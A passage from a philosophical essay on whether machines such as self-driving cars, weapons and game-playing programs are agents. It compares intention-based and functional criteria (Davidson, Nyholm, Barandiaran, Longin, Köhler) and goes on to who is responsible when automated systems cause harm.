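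The first premise is doubtful. Water has to contain hydrogen, but people used the word "water" for centuries without knowing about hydrogen. Davidson also never relied on the verb. He thought it correct to say that a man spilled his coffee even when someone jogged his hand, but he denied that the man was acting. So on his view "spill", in its ordinary meaning, can be true of someone who is not an agent, and he can say the same about "grind" and the gizzard.

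Hyman's definition is more useful against Davidson's three coffee cases. The man whose hand is jogged is the only spiller who does nothing intentional, but he is also the only one whose spill someone else started, so the cases do not show which difference matters. A case like Hyman's sleeper separates the two differences. Suppose a man dozing in an armchair flings out an arm and knocks over his cup. Nobody jogged him, and nothing he did was intentional. Hyman's definition counts this as an action and Davidson's criterion does not, and the three coffee cases give no reason to prefer either verdict.

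Hyman's definition seems to make the man with the jogged hand an agent too. The acid dissolves the zinc only because someone dropped the zinc in, and Alvarez and Hyman allow that inanimate agents may always need something to set them off. If needing a trigger does not stop the acid from being an agent, it is hard to see why the jog should stop the man, whose hand tips the cup, from being one. Alvarez and Hyman might answer that his hand spilled the coffee and he did not, since they distinguish what a person does from what the parts of his body do, but they say they are unsure where that boundary lies.

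Alvarez and Hyman's better objection concerns how to count actions. Jessica opens a trap by pulling a lever. Anscombe and Davidson would say that she performs one action with two descriptions. Alvarez and Hyman identify an action by its result, meaning the event the agent causes in performing it. The lever's moving and the trap's opening are different events, so on their view pulling the lever and opening the trap are different actions. If Jessica did not know that the lever worked the trap, then opening it was an action of hers that was not intentional under any description. If they are right, Davidson's criterion fails, because it requires every action to be intentional under some description.

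Davidson asked whether it is absurd to suppose that a queen who has poured poison into the king's ear still has something left to do. Alvarez and Hyman agree that she doesn't, but deny that it follows that she performed only one action. When a white billiard ball strikes a red one, nothing else needs to happen for the red ball to move, yet there are two events. This reply shows that Davidson's question does not prove that the queen performed only one action, but it does not prove Alvarez and Hyman's own view either. Much depends on how we choose to count actions, which ordinary speech does not settle.

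### Leaving room for simpler agents

A defender of the intentional criterion can accept all these examples and reply that it was only ever meant for the kind of agency found in adult humans. Lilian O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, considers where that kind begins. She imagines a bee that keeps trying to reach some nectar despite abundant evidence of a barrier. There is reason to doubt that the bee is an intentional agent, because it cannot give up a pursuit in the light of new information. A cat that stops stalking a pigeon and retreats when it notices a large dog can give up a pursuit in this way, even if it never thinks of the dog as a reason to retreat. A child who leaves an apple alone because it belongs to her friend does think about reasons. O'Brien suggests that the cat and the child still belong in one broad category, and that the capacity to recognise reasons may mark off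 a narrower one within it.

O'Brien also imagines a computer that has something like desires. In a certain informational state, it has an 80 per cent chance of suppressing a desire its designer gave it and a 20 per cent chance of acting on that desire. Neither the designer nor the surroundings wholly determine what it does. O'Brien still doubts that the computer itself is in control, since it may be only a place where causal processes happen. Critics of theories like Davidson's raise the same doubt about humans, complaining that if mental events cause bodily movements, the agent plays no part.

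It seems reasonable to treat the intentional criterion as an account of one kind of agency, although Davidson meant it to cover every action. But this makes the criterion much less useful for ruling things out. If there are simpler kinds of agent, finding that nothing the Lexus did was intentional would show only that it is not an intentional agent. We would still need an account of the simpler kinds. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that starting from intentional agency makes it difficult to say anything positive about what those simpler kinds are.

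The philosopher Fermín Fulda finds the same difficulty in work on bacteria. If agency presupposes cognition, we must treat bacteria as either automata or full-blown thinkers. He thinks they are too adaptable to be automata and too limited to be thinkers. He instead understands agency as a capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities for action that an environment offers.

### Agents that keep themselves going

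Bacteria are a problem for the functionalist too. A robot vacuum cleaner may map a room, plan a route, avoid the stairs and return to its charger. A bacterium performs far fewer functions, but many people who study simple organisms would sooner call the bacterium an agent. In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, set out three conditions that help to explain why:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity.
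- Interactional asymmetry: the system regulates its exchanges with its surroundings, and does not merely undergo them.
- Normativity: it regulates them in relation to norms, so that what it does can succeed or fail.

A bacterium builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from the water, so its boundary doesn't depend on an investigator's decision, as the boundary of a system made up of a thermostat and its furnace does. A bacterium that swims towards sugar also changes its own food supply, unlike one that drifts in a current. The standard for its swimming doesn't depend on anyone's wishes, because the bacterium will fall apart if it swims the wrong way for long enough.

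Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define agency as a self-sustaining organisation that adaptively regulates its interactions with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. They think even very simple models of protocells, the supposed forerunners of living cells, can meet these conditions. They do not restrict agency to living organisms, and other writers have since applied the conditions to language models.

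The vacuum cleaner regulates its exchanges with the room, at least when it steers round a chair. But a factory made its casing, and it does well if the floor is clean, which matters to its owner. It also does not have to keep working to exist. If somebody switches it off for a month, it will start again, whereas a bacterium whose chemistry stops for good soon ceases to be a bacterium.

A functionalist can reply that keeping itself going is also something a system can do. It can go on the list with obstacle avoidance, and an investigator can test for it without asking about intentions. If so, Barandiaran and colleagues have shown that the usual list was too short and that counting functions is a poor way to compare a bacterium with a robot. I see no obvious way for them to resist this reply, provided the functionalist admits that one function may matter more than many others.

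The functionalist might also deny that an agent must sustain itself. A hunger striker acts, and so does a soldier who throws himself on a grenade, though neither is keeping himself alive. One answer is that these people still have organised, self-maintaining bodies, even if the act harms them. But then self-maintenance is a condition for being able to act, and no longer explains what makes something an action. Another answer is that what sustains itself need not be a body. A smoker's habit, for example, sustains itself by leading him to smoke, even though smoking damages his lungs. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from protocells to human autonomy, and sensorimotor autonomy is among its themes. However, the more forms of self-maintenance count, the more easily a machine can qualify as an agent. List and Pettit's company, which earns the money that pays its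 staff and replaces them when they leave, may already qualify.

The normativity condition is the hardest for a functionalist to accommodate. A robot can fail to reach its goal, but Barandiaran and colleagues can ask what makes that goal the robot's own. The functionalist may reply that a goal belongs to whatever system it guides, wherever the goal came from. This is a disagreement about what agency is, so listing more of the robot's functions will not resolve it. In *Situated Agency* (2014), McGann starts from the same conditions and also asks whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or only something we ascribe to them.

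### The frog and the pellet

Perhaps proper functions could supply the missing norm. A frog's visual system exists because it helped earlier frogs eat, so its standard of success comes from natural selection and not from an owner. Desmond and Huneman call this the "selected effects" account of function and trace it to Wright, Millikan and Karen Neander. They contrast it with a more recent approach that begins with the goals of whole organisms.

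Frogs snap at flies, and also at small dark pellets moved past them. Whether snapping at a pellet is a mistake depends on what the frog's visual system is for. It is a mistake if the system is for detecting flies or food, but not if the system is for detecting small dark moving things.

Selection does not obviously favour one of these descriptions. Where frogs evolved, most small, dark, moving things were flies, and flies were food, so catching a small, dark, moving thing usually meant catching a fly and getting food. This resembles Scheffler's difficulty about which of several goals a device is pursuing, but experiments help less here. Testing a frog with a pellet shows what triggers the snapping, but not what the snapping is for.

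Millikan looks at what the rest of the frog does with the signal. Snapping and swallowing helped earlier frogs only when they brought in food, so the signal is about food and is wrong when a pellet triggers it. Neander looks at what the visual system itself can pick out, which is something small, dark and moving. She can point out that a biologist who found a frog snapping at pellets would not conclude that its eyes were defective. The philosopher Fred Dretske discussed the same problem using bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets guide them down, away from oxygen-rich water that would harm them. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them the wrong way, and it is unclear whether they have then misjudged where the safe water is or correctly detected the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske suggested that the answer becomes more definite in a creature that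 can detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ones, because then no single stimulus accounts for what it does.

Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions favour Millikan's answer because food, unlike pellets, keeps a frog alive. But this choice rests on an interest in the survival of the whole frog. Someone who wants to know how the eye works has good reason to choose Neander's description, under which the visual system of a frog with only pellets to snap at would do everything it was supposed to do while the frog starved. An investigator who wants to commit to neither can record that the frog snaps at small dark things that move. That record will be accurate, but it leaves out whether snapping at a pellet is a mistake.

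## The argument for starting with functions when the agent is a robot, 2017 to 2021

In his 2017 paper, Nyholm recommends describing robots with the caution of a biologist who records that a frog snaps at small, dark, moving things without taking a position on what it is trying to catch. Ethicists at the time were describing cars as making life-and-death decisions and weapons as choosing their own targets. Nyholm complains that they typically assumed, "without much argument", that such machines are agents. Anything that really makes decisions and choices is an agent in the ordinary sense, so describing machines this way already assumes that they are agents.

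### What Nyholm says about the order

Nyholm calls his approach functionalist, meaning that it distinguishes kinds of agency mainly by what agents can do. He is not proposing a theory of beliefs and desires like Putnam's or Lewis's. He says he has "no principled disagreement" with the alternative approach of Anscombe and Davidson for agency in general. But for robots and automated systems, he writes, "it appears better to first investigate what sorts of functions the systems can perform".

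Nyholm gives no reason in the main text for starting with functions. He moves straight to the simplest kind of agent, and returns to Anscombe and Davidson only to grant that some theorists would also want to discuss descriptions and reasons. He replies that his distinctions are enough for his purpose, which is to find out whether cars and weapons are sophisticated enough to act independently of people. This may justify leaving intentional action out of one paper, but it does not show that other investigators should postpone it.

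Nyholm's later book, *Humans and Robots* (2020), goes a little further. It starts from people's tendency to attribute minds and agency spontaneously to anything even remotely humanlike. Durt's review quotes him as holding that "the inner life of a robot is robotic in nature" and that we should not confuse it with a human's or an animal's. If so, words such as "believes" and "intends" may describe a robot badly even if it has some kind of inner life.

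Durt complains that the book's definitions of robots and human beings are vague. The remark about inner life is also vague, because "robotic in nature" means very little until someone explains what a robot's internal states do. That explanation would have to describe functions, so the remark gives some support to Nyholm's order of inquiry. A fuller case for that order has to draw on other writers.

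### Four kinds of agency

Nyholm distinguishes four main kinds of agency, each more demanding than the one before:

- Basic agency is pursuing goals on the basis of representations.
- Principled agency is doing so in a way that rules or principles regulate and constrain.
- Supervised and deferential agency is principled agency under an authority who can stop the agent or take over.
- Responsible agency is pursuing goals in a way that is sensitive to representations and regulated by rules, while also being able to understand criticism of what one does, and to defend or change it in the light of one's principles or of the criticism.

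All four kinds of agency can be domain-specific, meaning that the agent has them only within certain limits. Pettit's tidying robot has basic agency in a room with the right objects in it, and perhaps nowhere else. Nyholm illustrates principled and supervised agency with sport. Someone who only wants to get the ball into the goal needs only basic agency. A player who keeps to the rules has principled agency, and the presence of a referee makes it supervised. A player who can explain to the other team why a tackle was fair is on the way to responsible agency.

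Nyholm then considers an automated car. It heads for a destination using its sensors and an internal model of its surroundings, so he grants it basic agency. It also has principled agency, because its makers programmed it to follow traffic rules strictly. Either the person inside or the engineers can step in, so its agency is supervised. But it cannot discuss the reasons for and against what it does, so it is not a responsible agent. He sets these verdicts beside those for a small child and an adult:

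| Kind of agency or capacity | Automated car | Small child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised and deferential | Yes | Yes | Yes, but can also act without supervision |
| Responsible | No | No | Yes |
| Can act individually | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can take part in collaboration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can be the responsible authority in a collaboration | No | No | Yes |

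The car and the child differ in only one row of the table, partly because the first four verdicts are all domain-specific. Nyholm says that the child's agency is much less limited than the car's, but the table doesn't show this. A small child can fetch a toy, open a cupboard and follow a rule about not hitting people. The Lexus in Mountain View could do none of these things, and this is surely one of the largest differences between them.

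The one row in which they differ depends more on the people involved than on what either can do. Nyholm explains it with a child who plays with toys because it wants to, which is individual agency, and on another occasion rakes leaves because a parent has told it to and is watching, which is collaborative agency. Yet the child might rake in exactly the same way if it had thought of raking by itself. Nyholm denies individual agency to the car because passengers choose where it goes, while designers and lawmakers set its goals for safety and traffic rules. These reasons concern people's intentions. Supervision also depends on people, since the Lexus would have lost its "yes" in that row if the test driver had got out and the engineers had stopped monitoring it, although nothing in the car would have changed.

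The row for principled agency does concern functions, but acting in line with a rule is not the same as following it. A tram stays in its lane because of the rails, not because it follows a rule about lanes. To test whether a car follows such a rule, an engineer could put a short cut across a solid line in a simulator and see whether the car takes the longer, legal route, then delete the rule and run the test again. If the car takes the short cut only after the rule is deleted, the rule was guiding the car, though the car need not have understood it.

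### What an investigator can check

The most obvious reason for starting with functions is that people can check them, as the simulator test shows. Nyholm does not give this reason, but his method fits it. He reaches his first two verdicts on the car by citing descriptions of how such cars sense their surroundings and how engineers program them, without having to ask what it would take for a car to want something.

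In his master's thesis, *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, Tollon (2019) defends functional criteria for moral agency on similar grounds, arguing against Deborah Johnson. Johnson holds that behaviour counts as moral action only if an internal mental state, consisting of the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions, causes it. She also requires an outward event that affects someone who matters morally. She allows that computers may meet her other conditions but denies that they have the mental states.

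Tollon replies that nobody can directly observe another person's beliefs. We attribute beliefs to people because of what they do and say. If moral agency required internal states that others could verify, human beings would not qualify either, and Tollon thinks any acceptable account must count human beings as moral agents. He therefore proposes to judge people and machines alike by what an observer can establish.

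This argument confuses having a mental state with being able to prove that someone has it. Johnson requires only that the agent have the state. A man alone on an island may intend to build a raft even if nobody is there to find out. So Tollon has not shown that something can be an agent without internal states. But he gives a good reason to examine observable capacities first, since even people who think internal states are essential must look for evidence of them in what a system does.

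Tollon takes up Floridi and Sanders's suggestion that the right evidence for the investigator to use is what a video camera would record in 30 seconds. He seems unsure about it. In one note he says he is reporting the suggestion rather than advocating it, and in the next he says he believes it is correct. Thirty seconds of film would have shown the Lexus stopping for the sandbags and then moving off, but the film would have looked much the same if the test driver had been steering.

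We need not accept such a limit with a robot. Engineers can read a car's logs, change a line of its software and run the same journey again, whereas we cannot replay a person's morning with one belief removed. The comparison with other human minds therefore understates the case for starting with functions.

The advantage is smaller for machines that learn. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes systems whose developers write the rules of behaviour from those whose developers supply only a learning algorithm and something to learn from. With the first kind, an investigator can read the rules and check that the machine follows them. With the second, the design documents describe how the machine learned but not what it learned, so the investigator must rely much more on tests.

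### Grades of agency

One reason Nyholm gives for his list is that it shows that some forms of agency are much more sophisticated than others. This counts in favour of functions if the question about intentions allows only "yes" or "no", as it nearly does on Davidson's account. Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance* (2023), quote his claim that the difference between having any beliefs and desires and having none is "dramatic".

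Davidson argues that a creature has a whole system of beliefs or none, because each belief depends on others. For example, a woman cannot intend to pour a cup of coffee unless she understands what pouring is and believes that coffee is a liquid. Strasser and Wilby object that our ancestors would then have had to jump from no beliefs to a complete system, and that every growing child would have to do the same. They think both changes were much more gradual, and cite evidence that infants and animals have some of the relevant social abilities without the whole system.

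Grading gives functions an advantage over Davidson's version of the intention-based approach, but not over every version, because intentional action can come in grades too. Anscombe calls a bird's landing on a twig intentional without crediting the bird with a system of beliefs, and O'Brien places a cat somewhere between a persistent bee and a child who respects a friend's apple.

Longin wants a scale that includes both approaches. Longin argues that no present artificial system acts by Davidson's standard, because none has beliefs and desires that arise within the system itself. But every such system acts under the conditions set by Barandiaran and colleagues, since it is distinct from its surroundings, uses computing resources to affect them, and works towards a programmed goal. Neither standard explains why a humanoid robot should seem more of an agent than diagnostic software.

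Longin is too quick to say that all these systems meet the looser conditions. As Longin reports, Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to generate its own norms, and a goal set by a programmer does not obviously qualify. But the complaint about Davidson's standard still holds, and we still need a standard between his and the looser one.

For the middle of the scale, Longin borrows an idea from the psychology of children and nonhuman primates. Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly devised a "minimal theory of mind" to explain how a creature could predict what others will do without a concept of belief. Suppose a woman puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and somebody moves them to a shelf. To predict that she will go to the drawer, an observer needs to link her movements to a goal and remember where she last came across the keys, but need not think of her as believing anything.

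Longin would count an artificial system that can attribute goals to what it observes as an intermediate kind of agent. Most do not qualify. In Longin's view, even programs built on a model of beliefs, desires and intentions do not, because they record the state of the world and pursue goals without attributing goals to anything they observe. The Lexus's software predicted that the bus would yield, which resembles tracking what the bus driver intended. But Google did not say in its account whether the software linked the bus's movements to a goal or worked from how vehicles usually behave.

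It is odd to give this one ability so much weight, since it concerns understanding others. A robot that inspects a pipeline alone, plans its route, and tries another way when a valve is stuck may never meet anything that has a goal, yet it would still seem a better candidate for agency than a thermostat. Longin does suggest animal agency as another possible intermediate kind, and recommends looking at how systems compute, interact and learn. In practice, an investigator who did this would examine much the same evidence as one who followed Nyholm's approach. But Longin keeps Davidson's kind of agency at the top of the scale, whereas Nyholm's scale ends with the ability to answer criticism.

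### Triangles that chase and robots that cheat

The tendency Nyholm describes in his book suggests another reason for his order, though he does not state it. If people describe almost anything that moves in the right way as acting on purpose, how natural the description seems is poor evidence that it is true.

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened and closed like a door. They asked one group of 34 to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others wrote about living beings, mostly people, who chased, fought and escaped. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports that later studies have produced similar impressions with other simple patterns of movement.

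Asking about functions corrects the impression. The large triangle has nothing that registers where the disc is, because Heider and Simmel made the film by moving the shapes themselves. If they had moved the disc the other way, a real pursuer would have turned, but the triangle would have gone on "chasing" an empty space unless they had moved it too.

A robot is a harder case, because it usually has sensors. Serena Marchesi and colleagues (2019) showed just over 100 people a series of picture stories about iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child. Each story came with two explanations, one in terms of the robot's mind and one in terms of its mechanism, and people moved a slider towards the one they found more plausible. In one story, either iCub was trying to cheat by looking at an opponent's cards or it was off balance for a moment. On a scale from 0 for wholly mechanical to 100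 for wholly mental, the average answer was about 41, which leans slightly towards mechanism. Nobody suggested a mechanical explanation to Heider and Simmel's students, which may be part of why they so rarely gave one.

Descriptions of the same machine also vary with the observer. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Spatola and colleagues, who asked people how plausible they found various interpretations of scenes between humans and robots. Among East Asian participants, animistic beliefs, such as the belief that objects can have a spirit, went with attributing thought to the robot but had no effect on attributing emotion. Among Western participants, the pattern was reversed. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), cite a 2024 experiment in which some participants saw chatbots as agents and others did not. If everyone was responding to the same robots or chatbots, the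 machines cannot account for these differences.

Neither Anscombe nor Davidson asks which description people find natural, so a follower of Davidson could accept all these findings and still begin with reasons. Davidson himself said that it may be useful to say a missile wants to destroy an aeroplane, but this does not mean that it does.

The findings matter more for how investigators should work. Engineers and philosophers are as likely as anyone to see a chase where there is none, so it is sensible to write down what a machine does before calling it intentional. But this precaution works only if the functional terms are stricter than the intentional terms they replace. A term like "pursuing a goal" may be too loose, since Heider and Simmel's students would presumably have applied it to the triangle just as readily.

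### Whether "goal" and "representation" take sides

Starting with functions is also attractive because people who disagree about machine minds could do it together. Followers of Anscombe, Davidson and Dennett can all accept that the Lexus stopped for the sandbags. Nyholm's remark that he has no principled disagreement suggests that he would welcome this common ground, though he does not offer it as an argument for starting with functions.

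Nyholm's definitions make it difficult to postpone the controversial question. Even basic agency, as he defines it, requires goals and representations, and both are about something. If it is controversial whether anything in a machine is about anything, then his first question is at least as controversial as the one he wants to postpone.

One reply is that finding representations in a system does not yet show that it acts intentionally. This is correct, but it only shows that there are two controversial questions, and the first, whether the system has representations, is no easier to answer.

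Whether Nyholm's car passes the first row of the table depends on what "representation" means. A map is about a city only because people made it and use it that way, which Longin calls external intentionality. Davidson's kind of agency needs internal intentionality, which arises from the system itself, and Longin thinks present artificial systems lack it. If Nyholm's definitions require the internal kind, his car fails the first row and therefore the next three. If the external kind is enough, the car passes, but so far it has been shown to represent the road only in the way a map represents a city.

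The car does differ from the map in a more modest sense, because its internal model steers it. An engineer can test this by deleting the sandbags from the model while leaving them on a simulated road. If the car then drives into them, the model was what had kept it clear. Freire and colleagues report a similar experiment, in which researchers trained a system only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The system developed an internal record of the position on the board, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered that record. Altering an internal state is a way to find out whether a system uses the information in it. Freire and colleagues warn that reading the information off the state does not show this.

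People on every side could accept the result of such a test and still disagree about whether to call the state a representation. The drawback is that very simple devices also pass. The float in a toilet cistern rises and falls with the water, and if someone holds it up, the cistern stops filling. By this test, the float stands for the water level just as the car's model stands for the sandbags. The remaining differences are of degree, such as how many things a system tracks and how many ways it uses the record.

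So the objection succeeds against Nyholm's wording but not against his order of inquiry. An investigator can start with functions that every side can check, but "this machine has basic agency" should be a later finding.

### Whose goals a machine pursues

Even if a machine has a goal, the goal may not be its own. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), Popa imagines software that monitors its users' mental health. When the information about a user is ambiguous, the software overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises that person to seek help. According to Popa, we cannot explain this by the software's workings alone. We also have to consider that its designers wanted to encourage people to seek help.

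Popa grants that the software is an agent of a kind, since behaving as if it follows a goal may be enough for agency in a minimal sense. It can learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it, and such systems may set themselves smaller goals on the way to the main one. But the main goal belongs to the people who researched, designed and approved the software. Popa contrasts this with animals, whose goals of survival and reproduction do not come from a research programme.

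Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, start from a similar observation but reach a more negative conclusion. They argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency, partly because they operate within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". A list of functions would not settle this disagreement, because Popa could agree with Formosa and colleagues on everything the mental-health software does and still disagree with them about whether it is an agent.

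Nyholm's child with the rake is a good test of the harsher view. The parent set the goal, yet nobody doubts that the child is acting, so getting a goal from someone else cannot be enough to rule out agency. Formosa and colleagues might answer that the child, unlike the car, can make the goal its own or refuse it. That seems right, but whether the child can do so is a question about its abilities. An observer could check whether it keeps raking when the parent goes indoors, finds a quicker way that the parent had not thought of, or drops the rake for something it likes better. The Lexus was never going to abandon its trip to Castro Street for somewhere it preferred, and an investigator could establish that without first deciding who owns the goal.

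Popa also challenges the order of inquiry more directly. If the software's behaviour makes sense only in light of its designers' aims, it seems that we must know those aims before we can say what its functions are. This is true of some descriptions. "It errs on the side of caution" already refers to an aim, or at least to a danger that someone wants to avoid. "It reports a high risk whenever the answers are ambiguous" does not, and anyone could confirm it by giving the software ambiguous answers. The designers' aims explain why the software has this function, and they are plainly important for Popa's main purpose, which is to decide who is responsible when such systems fail, but we can identify the function before we ask about the aims.

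Design documents complicate this reply. They help make functions easy to check, but they also contain many intentions. A specification that says a component "anticipates other traffic" records what engineers hoped it would do, and in Mountain View the component did not anticipate the bus. Popa discusses the opposite case, in which a toy robot learns to race around a flat and injures a child. Nobody intended it to do that, so an investigator who copied the toy's functions from its specification would miss the most important one. Investigators therefore have to test each claim in a design document and look for functions that nobody wrote down.

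### Choosing which functions to look for

Even careful testing turns up too many functions. The Lexus could steer, stop and forecast, but it could also keep the rain off a passenger and flatten a tin can. Nobody thinks the last two bear on whether it was an agent. Cummins held that a part has a function only relative to an analysis of some capacity of the larger system, and here that capacity is acting. So we seem to need some idea of what acting is before we can list the relevant functions, and most philosophers take that idea from intentional action.

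Nyholm's own list supports this suspicion. To find out whether a robot has responsible agency, one would have to ask it why it did what it did, criticise its answer, and see whether it could defend itself or change its behaviour. This is very close to asking Anscombe's question "Why?", so Nyholm's most demanding kind of agency still depends largely on being able to answer that question.

An interest in intention can guide the choice of tests without deciding their results. A bridge inspector measures rust rather than paint colour because she cares about safety, but her concern does not affect how much rust there is. Similarly, someone who cares about intention may test whether a robot changes its plan when blocked, and the robot may fail.

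It is still difficult to choose which functions to list, because people with different ideas of agency choose different ones. Barandiaran and colleagues look for a system that maintains itself, Longin for one that can track others' goals, and Nyholm for one that can answer its critics. No experiment on a robot will show which of these matters most. But investigators can pool their lists, since each can check a robot for the functions the others chose, and postpone the argument about importance until they have the results.

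Timaite and Castelle would reject the whole exercise. They see agency as a status that people give to one another, and sometimes to machines, rather than something an individual has to any degree. This status can vary with the observer and the setting, so the useful question for them is how people come to treat something as an agent. The 2024 chatbot experiment fits this view, but we would expect the same result if agency were a property that some participants were bad at detecting. Even if Timaite and Castelle are right, whether a car stops for sandbags does not vary with the observer, so a record of the car's functions would still help people decide what status to give it.

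An investigator could instead start with intentions and say that the Lexus wanted to reach Castro Street. Strasser and Wilby think that some artificial systems do act in intentional and rational patterns, but only within the domain for which people designed them. Outside that domain, descriptions in terms of belief and desire no longer fit the systems' behavior. Strasser and Wilby propose an "AI-stance", between Dennett's design stance and his intentional stance, for machines that people interact with socially.

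The point about domains also applies to the Lexus. If a woman wants to reach Castro Street and her car breaks down, we expect her to walk, take a bus or ring a friend. If the Lexus broke down, it would stay where it was, and nobody would infer that it no longer wanted to get there. Saying that the car wants to reach Castro Street predicts its behaviour well enough while its wheels work and the road is usable. An investigator has to find out what the car can do to learn where that prediction stops being reliable, though guessing what it wants is a good way to decide what to test.

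## Whether a functional answer settles who is responsible, 2017 to 2026

Knowing what a car can do may not tell an investigator who is responsible for the damage when it hits something. Nyholm distinguished his kinds of agency with this problem in mind. He discusses the collision in Mountain View and a worse accident from May 2016, in which a Tesla in "autopilot" mode collided with a truck that its sensors had not detected, killing the man in the Tesla. Google accepted some responsibility for the Mountain View collision. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible", but promised to improve its sensors.

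### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when a machine does harm for which somebody apparently ought to be responsible, but nobody is. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked whom we should hold responsible if an autonomous weapon took part in what we would normally call a war crime. According to Nyholm's summary, Sparrow answered that the programmers cannot fully control or predict what the weapon will do, and the commanding officer's orders do not fully determine it. The weapon acts for reasons of its own, but it cannot suffer punishment, so it makes no sense to hold it responsible. According to Schieman, Sparrow inferred that no such weapon could satisfy the rules of just conduct in war, in so far as they require someone to answer for an unjustified killing.

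A responsibility gap requires more than a lack of control and foresight. Nyholm points out that anyone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does, even though they could not predict it. So the argument works only if the machine is also an agent in its own right. If a woman lends her car to a sober adult who then runs somebody over on purpose, his choice largely relieves her of blame. Sparrow's weapon must resemble this borrower enough to relieve the commanding officer of blame, but not enough to be blamed itself.

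Nyholm denies that present cars and military robots are so independent. People set the machines' main goals and supervise them, so he describes the machines as collaborating with people, under human authority. He compares this to an adult and a child robbing a bank. The robbery is the adult's idea. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult watches and would give orders if necessary. They act together, but we hold only the adult responsible.

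A passenger who supervises a car and could take over is in the adult's position. If a manufacturer monitors its cars and keeps updating them to drive as it thinks they should, its engineers are in that position instead. To decide who is responsible, Nyholm would ask who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works. He adds that ownership and people's roles also matter. He accepts that there could be a real responsibility gap if people lost control of a robot completely.

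An investigator can answer most of these questions without asking what anybody intended. But the answers only show whom to question. They don't show what that person did wrong. Suppose the adult had sent the child into the bank to collect a parcel, without knowing that the child would pull out a gun. The adult would still have initiated and supervised the errand, but would not be a bank robber.

### Supervising and acting together

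In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) accepts that current systems have supervised agency and agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible in these cases, but he denies that the people and machines are doing anything together.

Two people who happen to walk side by side are not going for a walk together. Philosophers who study the difference agree that acting together requires a shared intention, but disagree about what that is. Köhler thinks that the account by the American philosopher Michael Bratman gives Nyholm his best chance. If Anna and Ben are carrying a sofa downstairs, then on Bratman's account they share an intention to do so when:

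1. Anna intends that they carry it down, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends that they do it because of both these intentions, and by way of plans that fit together.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

A passenger may intend to use a self-driving car to get home, and the car may intend to drive to a certain address. The car can do its job even if neither intends that *they* drive home. The first condition can therefore fail even when the passenger supervises the car, so supervision is not enough for acting together. Scott Shapiro has extended Bratman's account to groups in which one member has authority over another, but his version keeps the first condition.

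Two other accounts of shared intention exclude machines altogether. John Searle treats shared intentions as a basic biological phenomenon. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who share an intention have obligations to each other, and Köhler thinks that only moral agents can have obligations. Gilbert's account, read in Köhler's way, would also exclude the small child in Nyholm's bank robbery example, so the robbers would not be acting together.

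Nyholm could reply that by "collaboration" he means only that one party works under another's supervision towards a goal the other has set. This would answer Köhler. But Nyholm wants to draw on existing theories of responsibility for collaboration, which are mostly about people who share an aim. If the car shares no aim with its passenger, it is unclear why those theories should apply.

### AlphaGo Zero's intentions

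Köhler combines the two accounts of agency. He agrees with Davidson that an agent's behaviour must be connected in the right way to its intentions, but he follows the functionalists in defining intentions by their causal role. He does not deny that machines have intentions of their own.

Köhler applies List and Pettit's conditions for agency to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go by playing against itself. The program has states that change with the position on the board, and these combine with information about how to win. It plausibly also has a state that specifies that the board should be one in which it has won, and it makes moves that tend to bring this about. Köhler concludes that the program is an agent and that its moves can therefore be intentional.

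He relies heavily on the program's success, but a state that only ranks the available moves might produce the same play as one that represents victory as a goal. Someone would have to examine the program to find out which kind of state it has. But if Köhler is right about intentions, examining what a system's internal states do is also a way to find out what it intends.

The same is true of shared intentions. A robot that carries one end of a sofa might slow down when its human partner stumbles, change its route to suit his, and put the sofa down if he walks away. Each ability is some evidence that its plans depend on his. On this view, the functions Nyholm examined were too simple to show that a car and its passenger act together, though he was not wrong to start with functions.

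### Dogs, horses and armed robots

Köhler proposes treating these machines as instruments instead. People already use minimal agents this way, for example when they ride horses or search for drugs with dogs. A police dog trainer has to prepare the dogs well enough for the job, make sure the user can control them, and explain the risks. The user must not set a dog on innocent people. Köhler thinks that people who design and use AI have similar duties, and that these should be stricter because people have much more control over AI systems than over animals. He also thinks that the adult in Nyholm's bank robbery example uses the child as an instrument.

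The comparison is a good reply to Sparrow. A dog acts on its own and may want to bite, but this does not free its owner from blame in the way that the borrower's choice frees the woman who lent her car. Köhler adds that a five per cent chance of harming a bystander is morally the same whether it comes from a dog or from a machine that is not an agent. If he is right, we can often decide who is responsible without deciding whether the machine is an agent.

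The unpredictability of learning systems does not change this. If nobody can predict how an armed robot will carry out its task, sending it into battle is reckless. If a machine is reliable but could still cause harm, its users are often responsible, depending on how likely and how serious the harm was. When the risk was low and everybody took due care, Köhler calls the harm an accident and says it is right that nobody is responsible for it.

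Recklessness, however, depends on what people knew. Two officers might send identical robots on identical missions. One knows that the robot is unpredictable, while the other has good reason to trust a false assurance that it is safe. Only the first officer is reckless, even though the robots' functions are the same.

### Several people and no common project

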